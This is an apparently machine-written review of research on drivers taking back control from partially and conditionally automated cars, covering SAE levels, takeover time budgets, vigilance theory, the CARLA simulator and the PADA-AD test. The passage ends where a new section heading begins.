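# Human supervision of automated driving and the handover of control: evidence from CARLA, other simulators and the road

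## The driver's task under partial and conditional automation

Driving automation is hardware and software that steers a road vehicle and controls its speed for sustained periods. Most cars that have it still depend on the person in the driver's seat. In some, that person must watch the road constantly and correct the system's errors. In others, the person may read or watch a film but must take the wheel back when the car signals that it has reached a limit. Researchers test both arrangements largely in driving simulators, including the open-source program CARLA, because it would be unethical to stage a motorway collision around an unsuspecting driver. We need evidence to judge how far it is reasonable to rely on the driver, and the first step is to establish exactly what the driver has to do.

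### Supervisor and fallback

The usual terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish in technically equivalent versions. It defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so the same car can run at Level 2 on one road and at Level 3 on the next.

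At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, watching the automation and the road and intervening when needed. In SAE's chart for lay readers, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the person counts as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". The definition does not guarantee a warning. If the software fails to detect a stopped lorry, the car may continue at the same speed, and the driver has to notice the error from the road or from the way the car moves. An error or system limit that occurs without a warning is called a silent failure.

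At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions and the driver may look away. The standard calls the person in this role the "fallback-ready user". According to the role table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this user must answer a takeover request in good time, react to a failure of the vehicle itself, such as a burst tyre, and decide whether and how to bring the car to a safe state. The table does not include watching for objects that the software has missed. A Level 3 system that is working properly has to detect and handle everything in its path. A silent failure is therefore worse at Level 3 than at Level 2, because the driver may well not be looking.

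Both kinds of automation have an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which engineers designed them. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of automation* gives the example of a Level 3 feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways. The feature must return control to the driver when the jam clears, the highway is about to end, or a snowstorm sets in. A map shows the end of a highway kilometres ahead, but a sensor failure or a collision in front of the car can come with almost no warning. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* lists both predictable and sudden events among the ordinary triggers of a takeover request, a visual, audible or tactile signal that the driver must resume control.

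If the driver does nothing, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. Level 4 automation must bring the car to a safe state without help, which separates it from Level 3. At Level 3 the fallback is officially the human, but SAE Update (2021) reported that the 2021 revision of the standard acknowledged "the possibility of some automated fallback". ISO/SAE give the example of a car that stops in its lane when the user fails to act. A stationary car in a live motorway lane is better than a moving car that nobody controls, but it is still a hazard to everyone behind it.

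According to the opening pages of the standard, the levels describe the role that the design expects each party to play, which may differ from what that party does. A driver who stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. This is sensible for a classification, since otherwise the level would change each time a driver glanced at a phone. But the classification is not evidence that a system is safe, because a person assigned to supervise it may not do so.

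### One handover at 100 km/h

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h while its driver watches a film. Roadworks have closed the lane ahead, and the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the hazard or its own limit. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, that researchers often set the time budget at 7 seconds for distracted drivers. At 100 km/h, the car travels 194 metres in that time.

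In that space the driver has to perceive the signal, work out what it means, look up and take in the traffic, choose between braking and changing lane, and get hands and feet back to the controls. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* lists the steps in roughly this order, but in practice they overlap. A driver can reach for the wheel before seeing the cones, for example. Takeover time ends with the first deliberate steering or pedal input. Liang and colleagues cite an average of 2.72 seconds across earlier experiments. The car travels 76 metres in that time, which leaves 4.28 seconds, or 119 metres, for the manoeuvre.

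The table follows the same car second by second. Its last column shows how hard the driver would have to brake, starting at that moment, to stop just short of the roadworks.

| Time since request | Distance covered | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 194 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 28 m | 167 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 56 m | 139 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 2.72 s | 76 m | 119 m | 3.2 m/s² |
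| 4 s | 111 m | 83 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 139 m | 56 m | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 s | 167 m | 28 m | 13.9 m/s² |

The braking figures follow from the constant deceleration needed to stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, which is *v*²/2*d*. With a time budget *B* and a takeover time *t*, the distance left is *v*(*B* − *t*), so the required deceleration is *v*/2(*B* − *t*). Because the remaining time is in the denominator, each further second of delay raises the required deceleration by more than the one before. A driver who starts to brake at 2.72 seconds must brake firmly, but not unusually hard. Starting at 5 seconds requires an emergency stop, and starting at 6 requires more deceleration than ordinary tyres can deliver even on dry asphalt.

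The average takeover time is therefore a poor guide to safety. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the mean, and these slower drivers are the ones in the bottom rows of the table.

The example simplifies in two ways. A real system may begin to slow the car as it issues the request, which extends the time budget. But after the first input the driver still has to bring the car under steady control, and a driver who prefers to steer round the obstruction may need another second or two to check whether the next lane is free.

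Engineers who choose a time budget have to commit themselves before they know how fast this particular driver will be. Liang and colleagues therefore propose to write it as a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time deliberately added beyond what the driver is expected to need, which is 4.28 seconds in the example. If the driver takes 5 seconds, the planned buffer is still 4.28 seconds, but only 2 seconds actually remain. Making the buffer very long does not solve the problem, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm.

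Papers also differ over where the time budget ends. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* subtracts a minimum safety distance from the distance to the hazard before dividing by the speed. At the same speed, a margin of 20 metres would reduce the 7 seconds above to 6.3.

### Where the clock stops

ISO 21959:2020, a standard for research on drivers and automation, defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to "the start of manual driving". Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret this phrase in two ways. Some measure to the first visible sign that the driver is physically ready, either hands back on the wheel or a press of the button that switches to manual. Others measure to the first deliberate input, which they usually detect when the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has travelled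 more than 10 per cent of its range.

Researchers time takeovers differently, and some stop measuring at an event that others treat as the start of a phase. *ViE-Take*, a dataset on drivers' emotions during takeovers, measures takeover time up to the button press. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* cites a scheme in which the takeover begins when the driver's hands and feet return to the controls and ends when the driver first brakes or steers.

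A hypothetical driver has her hands on the wheel 1.5 seconds after the request, presses the brake at 2.7 seconds and has the car running steadily in its lane at 6 seconds. Her takeover time would be 1.5 seconds in a study of physical readiness and 2.7 seconds in a study of deliberate input. The neuro-fuzzy paper mentioned above adds reaction, resumption of control and stabilisation together, so it would give 6 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 33 metres between the moment she has her hands on the wheel and the moment she brakes.

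In the studies that Liang and colleagues review, the time drivers take to become physically ready hardly varies between scenarios, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A researcher who measures only that time could wrongly conclude that heavy traffic or an absorbing film has no effect, because the effect comes later, as the driver works out what to do. This is a good reason to measure the time to the first deliberate input instead, and "takeover time" means that from here on unless a study measured it otherwise. Still, a threshold of 2 degrees detects only movement, so it cannot distinguish a driver who reacts in fright from one who has understood the scene.

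### What theory predicts

Psychologists worried about people who monitor machines long before cars could steer themselves. The most influential paper on the problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), mainly concerns chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, automate whatever they can, and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

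Her first concern is skill. Physical skills fade without use, especially fine timing, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Such an operator overcorrects, which makes the process swing around its target, and then cannot tell whether the fault or the correction is causing the swings. This happens when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. For cars, this predicts that drivers who resume control will weave and overshoot more than drivers who meet the same obstacle after steering all along. If the two groups steered equally well, the prediction would be wrong, at least for short drives. The claim that skills fade over time is harder to test, because it requires months of ownership rather than an hour in a simulator. It may also apply less to drivers than to plant operators, since most owners of partly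 automated cars still drive by hand every day.

Bainbridge's point about information seems to transfer better. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once has no such preparation and can decide only on minimal information. The motorway driver above gets 7 seconds. If Bainbridge is right, a longer time budget should improve the choice of manoeuvre as well as its smoothness, and an experiment that varied the budget and found equally good decisions would count against her. She concluded that the response to failures that unfold within a few seconds must be automatic, whatever the investment, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Seven seconds is uncomfortably close to that category,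 and her argument implies that it is better to rely on a good minimal risk manoeuvre than on a fast driver.

She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. For example, a lane-keeping system could hide a slow loss of tyre pressure by steering against it. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Her warning suggests a testable prediction that drivers should catch an abrupt failure sooner than a gradual one that carries the car equally far out of its lane.

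In discussing monitoring, Bainbridge drew on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. He began them because wartime British airborne radar observers, though trained and highly motivated, missed more submarines the longer they kept watch. Mackworth had volunteers watch a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, for up to two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent within the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews published by the US National Academies. Later experiments repeatedly found this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15 minutes.

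Bainbridge concluded from this that nobody can watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, and that monitoring for rare faults is therefore "humanly impossible". A loss of 10 per cent is too small to support that claim. Even a modest loss could matter on the road, though, because the events a supervisor misses are the ones the supervisor is there to catch. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or abolished the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A dashboard message reminding the driver to pay attention is similar to such urging, so it may not help either.

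Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from background noise, separates two possibilities. Suppose that at each moment the driver has some amount of evidence that something is wrong. It varies around a mean μ₀ when all is well and around a higher mean μ₁ during a failure, with the same spread σ in both cases. The driver's sensitivity is

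*d*′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

and the driver intervenes once the evidence passes a personal threshold, the criterion. Misses increase if sensitivity drops, and they also increase if the driver, after a long uneventful stretch, comes to demand more evidence before acting. *The vigilance decrement* adds that the observer may just have stopped looking, which in the data can resemble a mixture of the two. Each cause would call for a different remedy, and counting missed failures cannot tell them apart. An experimenter would also need the needless interventions and a record of where the driver was looking.

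For a Level 2 driver, the theory predicts that the share of silent failures caught in time falls as the drive goes on, with most of the loss in the first half hour. A study would refute this if it placed one failure after 5, 20 or 40 minutes, with different drivers for each time, and found no difference in the share caught. Each driver should face only one failure because people detect frequent signals better than rare ones. Practice with frequent signals also improves later performance even once they have become rare, according to the National Academies chapter. Supervising a car in an experiment with a failure every few minutes is therefore easier than supervising one that errs once in several months.

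However, a driver can watch the road without fully understanding it. Endsley's (1995) *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* models how people who run changing systems keep track of them. For a driver, situation awareness means noticing what is on the road, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and Endsley identified attention and working memory as critical limits on it. A Level 3 driver who has been watching a film therefore has to rebuild awareness from very little after a request to take over. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* counts supervisory control and the passive processing of information among the forms of "out-of-the-loop" performance, the poorer performance of people who no longer act on the system themselves. On this view, even a Level 2 driver who keeps both eyes on the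 road knows less about it than someone who is steering.

It is easy to test in a simulator whether passive watching by itself weakens awareness. The experimenter freezes the scene without notice, blanks the screens and asks where the other vehicles were and what they were about to do. If supervisors answered as well as manual drivers who had looked at the same things, that would be evidence against the idea. If supervisors answered worse but avoided just as many collisions, the idea would remain plausible but matter much less in practice.

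Whether drivers watch the road depends partly on how much they trust the automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much and so failing to monitor it) from disuse (neglecting it or switching it off). They named several influences on monitoring, including workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it displays its state. This leads to the prediction that the better a Level 2 car has driven so far, the later its driver will notice when it goes wrong. Researchers could test this by giving matched groups either a flawless or a visibly clumsy system, then the same silent failure. Equally fast reactions in both groups would refute the prediction.

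Disuse commonly begins with false alarms, which are hard to avoid when hazards are rare. If a detector catches 99 per cent of hazards, gives a false alarm on only 1 per cent of harmless checks, and meets a hazard in one check in a thousand, then 100,000 checks will produce 99 justified alarms and 999 false ones. About ten alarms in eleven are therefore false, although the detector is very good. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often ignore how rare hazards are when they balance false alarms against misses. This predicts that Level 3 drivers who have answered several pointless requests to take over will respond more slowly, or not at all, to one that matters. Parasuraman and Riley also cautioned that large individual differences make it difficult to predict how people will use automation, so the prediction applies to group averages and is a poor guide to any one driver.

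They also used the term "abuse" for the practice of designers and managers automating functions without regard to the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. This repeats Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) comes close to describing Level 2. It calls the change from active controller to passive monitor a potentially problematic design choice, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the outcome.

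### The case for a better driver

A reasonable counterargument, which shares some of the same premises, is that supervisors should notice hazards earlier than manual drivers do. If attention is limited, and holding a lane and a safe gap takes up part of it, then a car that does both should leave the driver more attention for hazards such as a child near the kerb or brake lights four cars ahead.

Bainbridge conceded that people in manual control notice abnormal changes in the variables they use for the task, but may be just as poor as monitors at noticing changes in others. A fair test therefore has to compare supervisors with manual drivers, who also miss things, and not with an ideal observer. Detection also does not always decline much during a long watch. The National Academies chapter describes experiments with complex displays, where a signal could appear in 6 to 36 places. Detection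 declined slightly or not at all over several hours, although people still missed a fair number of signals. In another experiment, detection that had become automatic through several hundred practice trials stayed stable throughout the watch. A busy road looks more like the complex displays than like the bare clock face of the classic vigilance test, though an empty motorway at night does not. Experienced drivers have also had far more than several hundred trials at spotting brake lights.

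*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the discipline more broadly for treating the variability of human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that this variability is an indispensable asset, without which few of the discipline's own solutions would work. In a car, an example would be a driver who slows down because a van ahead is wandering in its lane, well before any system has a reason to issue a takeover request. Studies that measure only how long people take to respond to a staged failure do not capture this behaviour.

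Supervision could beat manual driving if drivers give their spare attention to the road, but Bainbridge and Mackworth are right if it goes to a phone or to daydreams. Supervision may also use up attention instead of freeing it. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Both views could be true of the same driver, who might notice hazards better than a manual driver in the first ten minutes and worse after forty. To find out, an experimenter has to expose manual drivers and supervisors to the same hazards, early and late in the drive, and record where they look. A short drive with alert volunteers who expect something to happen would mostly test the claim that supervision can beat manual driving.

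## How CARLA and other simulators test a human supervisor

To test these predictions, a researcher has to present every driver with the same fault in the same traffic. A driving simulator makes this possible, and CARLA is one that anyone can download, inspect and change for free. But its developers built it to test driving software, so it lacks much of what an experiment with a human driver needs.

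### What CARLA provides

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced the CARLA simulator, short for Car Learning to Act, in *CARLA* (2017). They wanted research groups to train and test driving software without paying for a robotic car, and to stage events too dangerous for a real street, such as a child running into the road. Existing open-source racing simulators had no junctions or pedestrians, and commercial games set in cities gave researchers little control over events. The first version of CARLA had two small towns with a total of 4.3 km of road.

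The program has two parts, a server and a client. The server calculates how everything in the simulated world moves and draws the pictures, using Unreal Engine, a software package for making video games. The client is a separate program that sends the server commands to steer, accelerate or brake the car, or to change the weather, the density of traffic or the car's sensors. The server sends sensor readings back. A person can take the software's place because the server takes only three values to move the car (steering, throttle and brake), and a script can read these from either a steering wheel and pedals or a neural network.

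CARLA simulates the car's sensors too. For a virtual camera, the server draws the view from a chosen point on the car. CARLA's current documentation also lists lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar. For research on drivers, the server's exact record of every vehicle's position may matter more than any of these sensors, because researchers can use it to calculate the time to collision (the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) without measurement error.

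A module called the Traffic Manager drives the other cars, and a companion program, ScenarioRunner, stages particular events. According to CARLA's release history, ScenarioRunner arrived in December 2018, the Traffic Manager a year later, and a deterministic version of the Traffic Manager in December 2020. Deterministic traffic behaves the same way each time if the starting conditions and the test car's behaviour are the same. With human drivers, the traffic differs from one driver to the next within minutes, because one brakes earlier than another and the cars behind adjust. The researcher therefore has to script the vehicles that matter to the critical event.

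Scripting scenarios is laborious. *CARJAN* (2025), which presents a visual tool for building them, reports that even a minor error in a CARLA script can shut the simulator down without a clear explanation. A shutdown is a bigger problem in an experiment with people than in a software test, because a participant who has already seen the hazard cannot be surprised by it again.

CARLA's simulated clock advances in steps, and the real time the server needs to compute each one can vary. By default, the server runs as fast as it can. In synchronous mode, which the developers restored in CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019), it computes one step and then waits for the client's signal before computing the next. CARLA's *Configuring the simulation* gives a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, or 20 steps per simulated second, as an example. It warns against using fewer than 10 steps per simulated second because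 the physics then falls out of sync with the rest of the simulation. With synchronous mode and a fixed step, even slow driving software receives every frame.

A human driver reacts in real time, even when the simulation runs slowly. If the computer needs 0.07 seconds to calculate each step of 0.05 seconds, the simulation runs at 71 per cent of real speed. A time budget of 7 simulated seconds then gives the driver 9.8 real seconds, and a takeover that really took 2.8 seconds is recorded as 2.0 on the simulation's clock. The client therefore has to keep the steps in time with the real clock, the computer has to be fast enough, and the researcher should record both simulated and real time. The step length also limits precision, since a car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 0.05 seconds.

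The current version is CARLA 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8. Its main purpose is still driving software. TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced in November 2026 that it had helped add built-in Autoware support to CARLA 1.0. Much research still uses the older 0.9 series. When the developers moved CARLA to a newer engine in *release 0.10.0* (2024), they expected the two branches to coexist because some users depended on features not yet transferred. Researchers should therefore state which version they used, or another laboratory may be unable to repeat the experiment.

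### Adding a driver

People have driven in CARLA since its first year. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a human driver used a steering wheel and pedals while watching a single view of 800 by 600 pixels, to produce examples from which software could learn. In a takeover experiment, the driver also needs a wide display or a headset, with mirrors, to check the next lane. An eye tracker has to record where the driver looks, and a motor in the steering wheel has to reproduce the forces that a driver feels in a real car (force feedback).

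The experiment also needs a switch between automated and manual control. While the automation is on, the client sends the software's commands to the server. When the driver brakes or turns the wheel past a threshold, the client sends the driver's commands instead. If the physical wheel has stayed centred while the software steered through a bend, the car's front wheels straighten at takeover and the car runs wide through no fault of the driver. A motor should therefore turn the physical wheel to match the software's steering.

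Several research groups have built extensions that supply some of these parts. *CARLAverse* (Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten, 2026) compares them and presents a new one. DReyeVR (2022) is a modified copy of CARLA that shows the world in a virtual reality headset. JOAN (2023), a tool for human factors research, uses CARLA's ordinary programming interface and USB devices. Both focus on a single driver at a single simulator. A headset lets the driver look over a shoulder but hides real objects, so screens would make it easier to study drivers using their own phones. A modified copy is harder to maintain because someone has to transfer the changes to each new version of CARLA.

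A toolkit from Aalto University and Lund University contributes events instead of hardware. Mihaylova, Reitmann and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Conflict Situations in Autonomous Driving Simulation using CARLA*, use "conflict" for a situation in which the automation is uncertain how to proceed. They chose conflicts that earlier researchers had rated as highly urgent:

- lane markings that vanish, either because the road has none or because of heavy rain at sunset;
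- a parked car that narrows the road;
- an obstacle that blocks the whole lane;
- a failing camera, which they simulate by adding random noise to the image;
- a motorway slip road that ends before the car has found a gap.

The toolkit draws the car's predicted path on the road and shows the lane detector's confidence. When confidence falls below a chosen threshold, the toolkit displays a takeover request and can also play a sound. Mihaylova and colleagues chose a simple lane detector that they acknowledge is not state of the art. It is adequate for producing failures on demand, but not for estimating how often a good system would fail. They describe the toolkit as a first step towards experiments and report no results from drivers.

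CARLAverse, from Karlsruhe University of Applied Sciences, has the widest scope of the four. It puts drivers, cyclists on stationary bicycles and pedestrians in headsets into the same simulated street, because scripted pedestrians do not hesitate, gesture or make eye contact as people do. For takeover research, it lets driving software override the driver's pedals or apply force to the steering wheel. Its force-feedback program simulates a spring whose centre the software can move, which is one way to make the physical wheel follow the automation through a bend.

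### Delay in the steering

When a driver turns the wheel of a moving car, the front tyres push it back towards the centre, and the driver steers partly by feeling that force. A simulator has to calculate the force and reproduce it with a motor. If a central server does the calculation, Rebling and colleagues write the total delay as

*T*(central) = *t*(input) + *t*(network, out) + *t*(physics) + *t*(network, back) + *t*(motor)

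If the driver's own computer does it, both network terms disappear:

*T*(local) = *t*(input) + *t*(physics) + *t*(motor)

If the input takes 3 milliseconds, the physics 2 and the motor 5, and a message between two cities takes 20 milliseconds each way, the central arrangement has a delay of 50 milliseconds and the local one 10. Rebling and colleagues say such forces often need updating more than 100 times a second, and up to 1,000 times. At 500 updates a second, the extra 40 milliseconds make each force 20 updates further out of date.

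If a simulator's steering feedback is delayed, the driver feels resistance from an earlier wheel position, turns too far and has to steer back, so the steering oscillates. Delay can also cause nausea, but the oscillation is a bigger problem for this research because Bainbridge predicted that people who resume control would overcorrect in the same way. A slow simulator could therefore produce the result she predicted in drivers who have lost no skill. Comparing them with manual drivers in the same simulator only partly solves this, because the manual drivers have had the whole drive to get used to the delay, while the drivers taking over first experience it at the takeover.

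CARLAverse therefore calculates the tyre forces of each participant's vehicle on that participant's computer. The central server handles the other traffic, the traffic lights, the weather and collisions, and the computers exchange little more than positions. The remaining delay now affects where other participants appear on the road, and the program smooths their movement between updates. If the connection to the motor fails, a safety routine cuts all force to the wheel.

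This design must shorten the delay compared with a distant server, but Rebling and colleagues leave quantitative validation to companion papers, so it is hard to judge whether the remaining delay is small enough. A laboratory that runs CARLA on a single computer for one driver has no network delay to remove. Local physics matters mainly for experiments that link several people, such as one in which a driver receives a takeover request just as a real person in another laboratory steps off the kerb.

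Laboratories with larger budgets can buy a commercial simulator. One example is SILAB, the driving simulation software of the Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences, which also has a moving simulator cabin. Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022), in *PADA-AD Test*, recommend a moving cabin for takeover studies because earlier research found that motion affects how drivers perform and how they rate the situation. Rebling and colleagues, who are promoting an alternative, object that commercial products are expensive and tie the buyer to one vendor's equipment. Their objection matters for replication, since anyone can download a CARLA experiment and run it. Their own system still needs a commercial licence for its moving-platform module.

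### A takeover experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who take back control from a Level 3 car handle a hazard worse than people who have been steering all along. The route is a straight motorway about 35 km long, and every car travels at 100 km/h. At one point the lane markings disappear. If nothing else happened, drivers could cope by holding the wheel steady, and the ratings that Mihaylova and colleagues use place missing markings at the lowest level of difficulty for the driver. So the researcher adds a broken-down car in the same lane, hidden behind a low crest.

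The lane detector reports its confidence in every frame. If the live value triggered the takeover request, random variation would give some drivers more time to respond than others. The researcher instead runs the route many times without a driver, finds where confidence reliably drops below the threshold, and programs the request for that point. The broken-down car stands 222 metres further on, which gives a time budget of 8 seconds, and comes into view over the crest just as the automated car issues the request. The automation holds its speed until the driver acts. This is harsher than beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it gives every driver the same time budget.

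The experiment compares three groups of drivers. The first drives manually and receives no takeover request, the second uses the automation without any other task, and the third uses it while doing a secondary task. For this task, Schömig and colleagues suggest having the driver repeatedly find the largest of many circles on a screen so low that the road is out of view. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of giving up the steering, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the secondary task. Without the second group, the researcher could not separate these effects.

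Each driver meets the hazard once, after 8, 14 or 20 minutes. The researcher assigns the time at random, with equal numbers of drivers at each time in every group. If the hazard always came at the same minute, the researcher could confuse the effect of the automation with that of a long drive, and participants might warn one another about it. Because markings are part of the map, the simplest method is to prepare three versions of the motorway, one for each time.

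All participants first drive manually for 5 to 10 minutes to get used to the controls, which also shows who is prone to simulator sickness. They then practise one announced takeover on an empty road. Schömig and colleagues advise leaving out the practice takeover if the study asks whether drivers understand the takeover request without instruction. The practice is needed here because the manual drivers have nothing new to learn, so any confusion about the request would make the automation look worse.

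Giving each driver a single hazard preserves the surprise but yields only one takeover per driver. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), an experiment needs about 64 drivers in each of two groups to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. With ten in each group, it would reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

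At every step, the computer logs both clocks, every vehicle's position and speed, the steering angle, the pedals, the detector's confidence, the automation's state and the direction of the driver's gaze. CARLA's recorder can replay the drive afterwards, and a video shows when the driver's hands reached the wheel. The researcher also archives the simulator's configuration, including the steering wheel's resistance, because another laboratory would need it to repeat the experiment.

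An imaginary driver from the group with the secondary task looks up 0.7 seconds after the request sounds and checks a mirror at 2.1 seconds. At 2.9 seconds she brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and at 5.4 seconds she moves into the next lane. The table shows what the log would give for her. Most of the calculations follow those that Schömig and colleagues recommend.

| Measure | Calculation | Her result | Weakness |
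|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Request until the first deliberate steering or pedal input | 2.9 s | A startled stamp on the brake counts as a fast takeover |
| Gaze | Request until the first look at the road, and at a mirror | 0.7 s and 2.1 s | Looking is not the same as understanding |
| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value before she leaves the lane | 3.4 s | Ignores traffic behind |
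| Peak deceleration | Highest value between the request and the obstacle | 2.0 m/s² | Also low for a driver who never reacts |
| Lane position | Standard deviation over the 10 s after the obstacle | 0.3 m | Delay in the simulator increases it |
| Criticality rating | Her rating from 0 to 10 just after the event | 5 | She cannot rate a danger that she did not notice |
| Workload rating | Questionnaire after the drive | 55 out of 100 | Covers the whole drive, from memory |

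Manual drivers have no takeover time, so researchers need other measures to compare them with drivers supervising automation and determine whether automation made the driver worse. Takeover time, which studies often report, may still show that one warning works faster than another.

### An attempt at a standard test

If every laboratory designs its own hazard, time budget and secondary task, nobody can tell whether two results differ because of the drivers or because of the design. Schömig and colleagues developed the PADA-AD test to address this problem, with funding from a research association of German car manufacturers and suppliers. PADA stands for perception, awareness, decision and action, which are the steps of a takeover, and AD stands for automated driving.

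The driver covers twelve 2 km sections of three-lane motorway in about 15 minutes. In each section, the automation drives at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds while the driver does the task with the circles. The car then issues a takeover request. In eight sections, four striped beacons appear across the lane at that moment, 221 metres ahead, which gives the driver 8 seconds before reaching them. The driver has to move one or two lanes to the left or right. The other four sections need no lane change, so drivers cannot learn to swerve at every signal.

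In half of the eight sections with an obstacle in the driver's lane, another car is approaching in the lane the driver needs to move into. For a single lane change, it appears 20 metres behind and travels at 113 km/h. If the driver stays at 100 km/h, it draws level after about 5.5 seconds and blocks the lane change shortly before the beacons. The driver has to notice it, brake and let it pass before changing lanes. A test that recorded only the first movement of the wheel or pedal would miss most of this response.

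Schömig and colleagues tried several versions before they settled on these numbers. When they cut the time budget from 8 seconds to 5.5, drivers braked sooner and hit the obstacle more often, but took about as long to look in a mirror. Many evidently acted before they had taken in the traffic. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument that people who must act at once decide on minimal information. However, the comparison is between two separate studies, with 20 drivers for each time budget.

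In another version of the test, with a Level 2 system, thirty drivers watched a video, as instructed, while the car approached obstacles without issuing a takeover request. Ten received a warning whenever they looked away for more than 4 seconds, ten received a prompt to monitor the road 10 seconds before the obstacle, and ten received nothing. Drivers who received either alert tended to intervene sooner, but no difference was statistically significant, because people varied so much in how often they looked up. With such small groups, this result is weak evidence that the alerts make no difference.

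The test's main weakness is its lack of realism. The requests come little more than a minute apart, so drivers expect them. The obstacles and approaching cars also appear suddenly, so drivers gain nothing by glancing up every few seconds. Schömig and colleagues made the hazards appear this way to give all drivers the same awareness at the moment of the request, which suits their main purpose of comparing warnings. They add that the number of collisions could also serve as an absolute measure of safety. This is harder to accept, because drivers learn to expect a request but cannot anticipate the hazard.

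### How the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion

In the first trial of the test, six employees of the institute took over in response to either an urgent tone or a soft chime. With the chime, they braked later and harder, steered more sharply, and had more trouble keeping to their lane after the obstacle. The minimum time to collision was about the same with both sounds, so that measure alone would not show these differences. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a second trial with ten outside drivers also found slower takeovers with the chime.

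Hard braking can even improve the minimum time to collision. For example, two drivers in the experiment above could both start to brake 3 seconds after the request, with 139 metres left, and stay in their lane. One brakes at 3.5 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s². A third car follows each of them 1.5 seconds behind. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| | Moderate braking | Hard braking |
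|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 3.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Minimum time to collision with the obstacle | 4.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Distance to the obstacle after stopping | 29 m | 91 m |
| The car behind | Stops in time | Hits the braking car |

This happens because the speed falls along with the gap during braking. At speed *v* and distance *d* from a stationary obstacle, the time to collision is *d*/*v*. Under a deceleration *a*, it changes at the rate *ad*/*v*² − 1, so it rises immediately if *a* is greater than *v*²/*d*, which is twice the deceleration needed to stop at the obstacle. If a driver brakes harder than this, the time to collision is lowest when braking starts, whereas under moderate braking it keeps falling for several more seconds. The measure therefore gives a better score to the driver who causes the rear-end collision.

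Measuring only takeover time can lead to the opposite error. Schömig and colleagues tested a light in the door mirror that flashed when a car was approaching in the lane the driver needed. When drivers had 8 seconds to take over, the light shortened takeover times in that situation but did not improve the quality of the takeover. When they had 5.5 seconds, it no longer shortened takeover times, but drivers who had the light collided less often with the car behind. A researcher who recorded only takeover time would recommend the light for 8-second takeovers and reject it for 5.5-second ones, even though it helped more in the shorter takeovers.

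Braking also does not reliably show what the driver has understood. Many drivers in these trials braked unnecessarily, probably because pressing the pedal was the easiest way to switch the automation off, so their takeover times partly reflect the design of the switch. To guard against such errors, a researcher can define a successful takeover before the experiment, with criteria that include the traffic behind and the driver's lane control afterwards, and use reaction times to explain why some drivers failed.

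## Simulator experiments in which the car requests a takeover

In most takeover experiments, the car gives a clear signal a fixed number of seconds before the hazard. A silent failure gives no such warning, so these experiments show roughly the best that a distracted driver can do. Engineers use them to decide how early a car should request a takeover.

### Five seconds or seven

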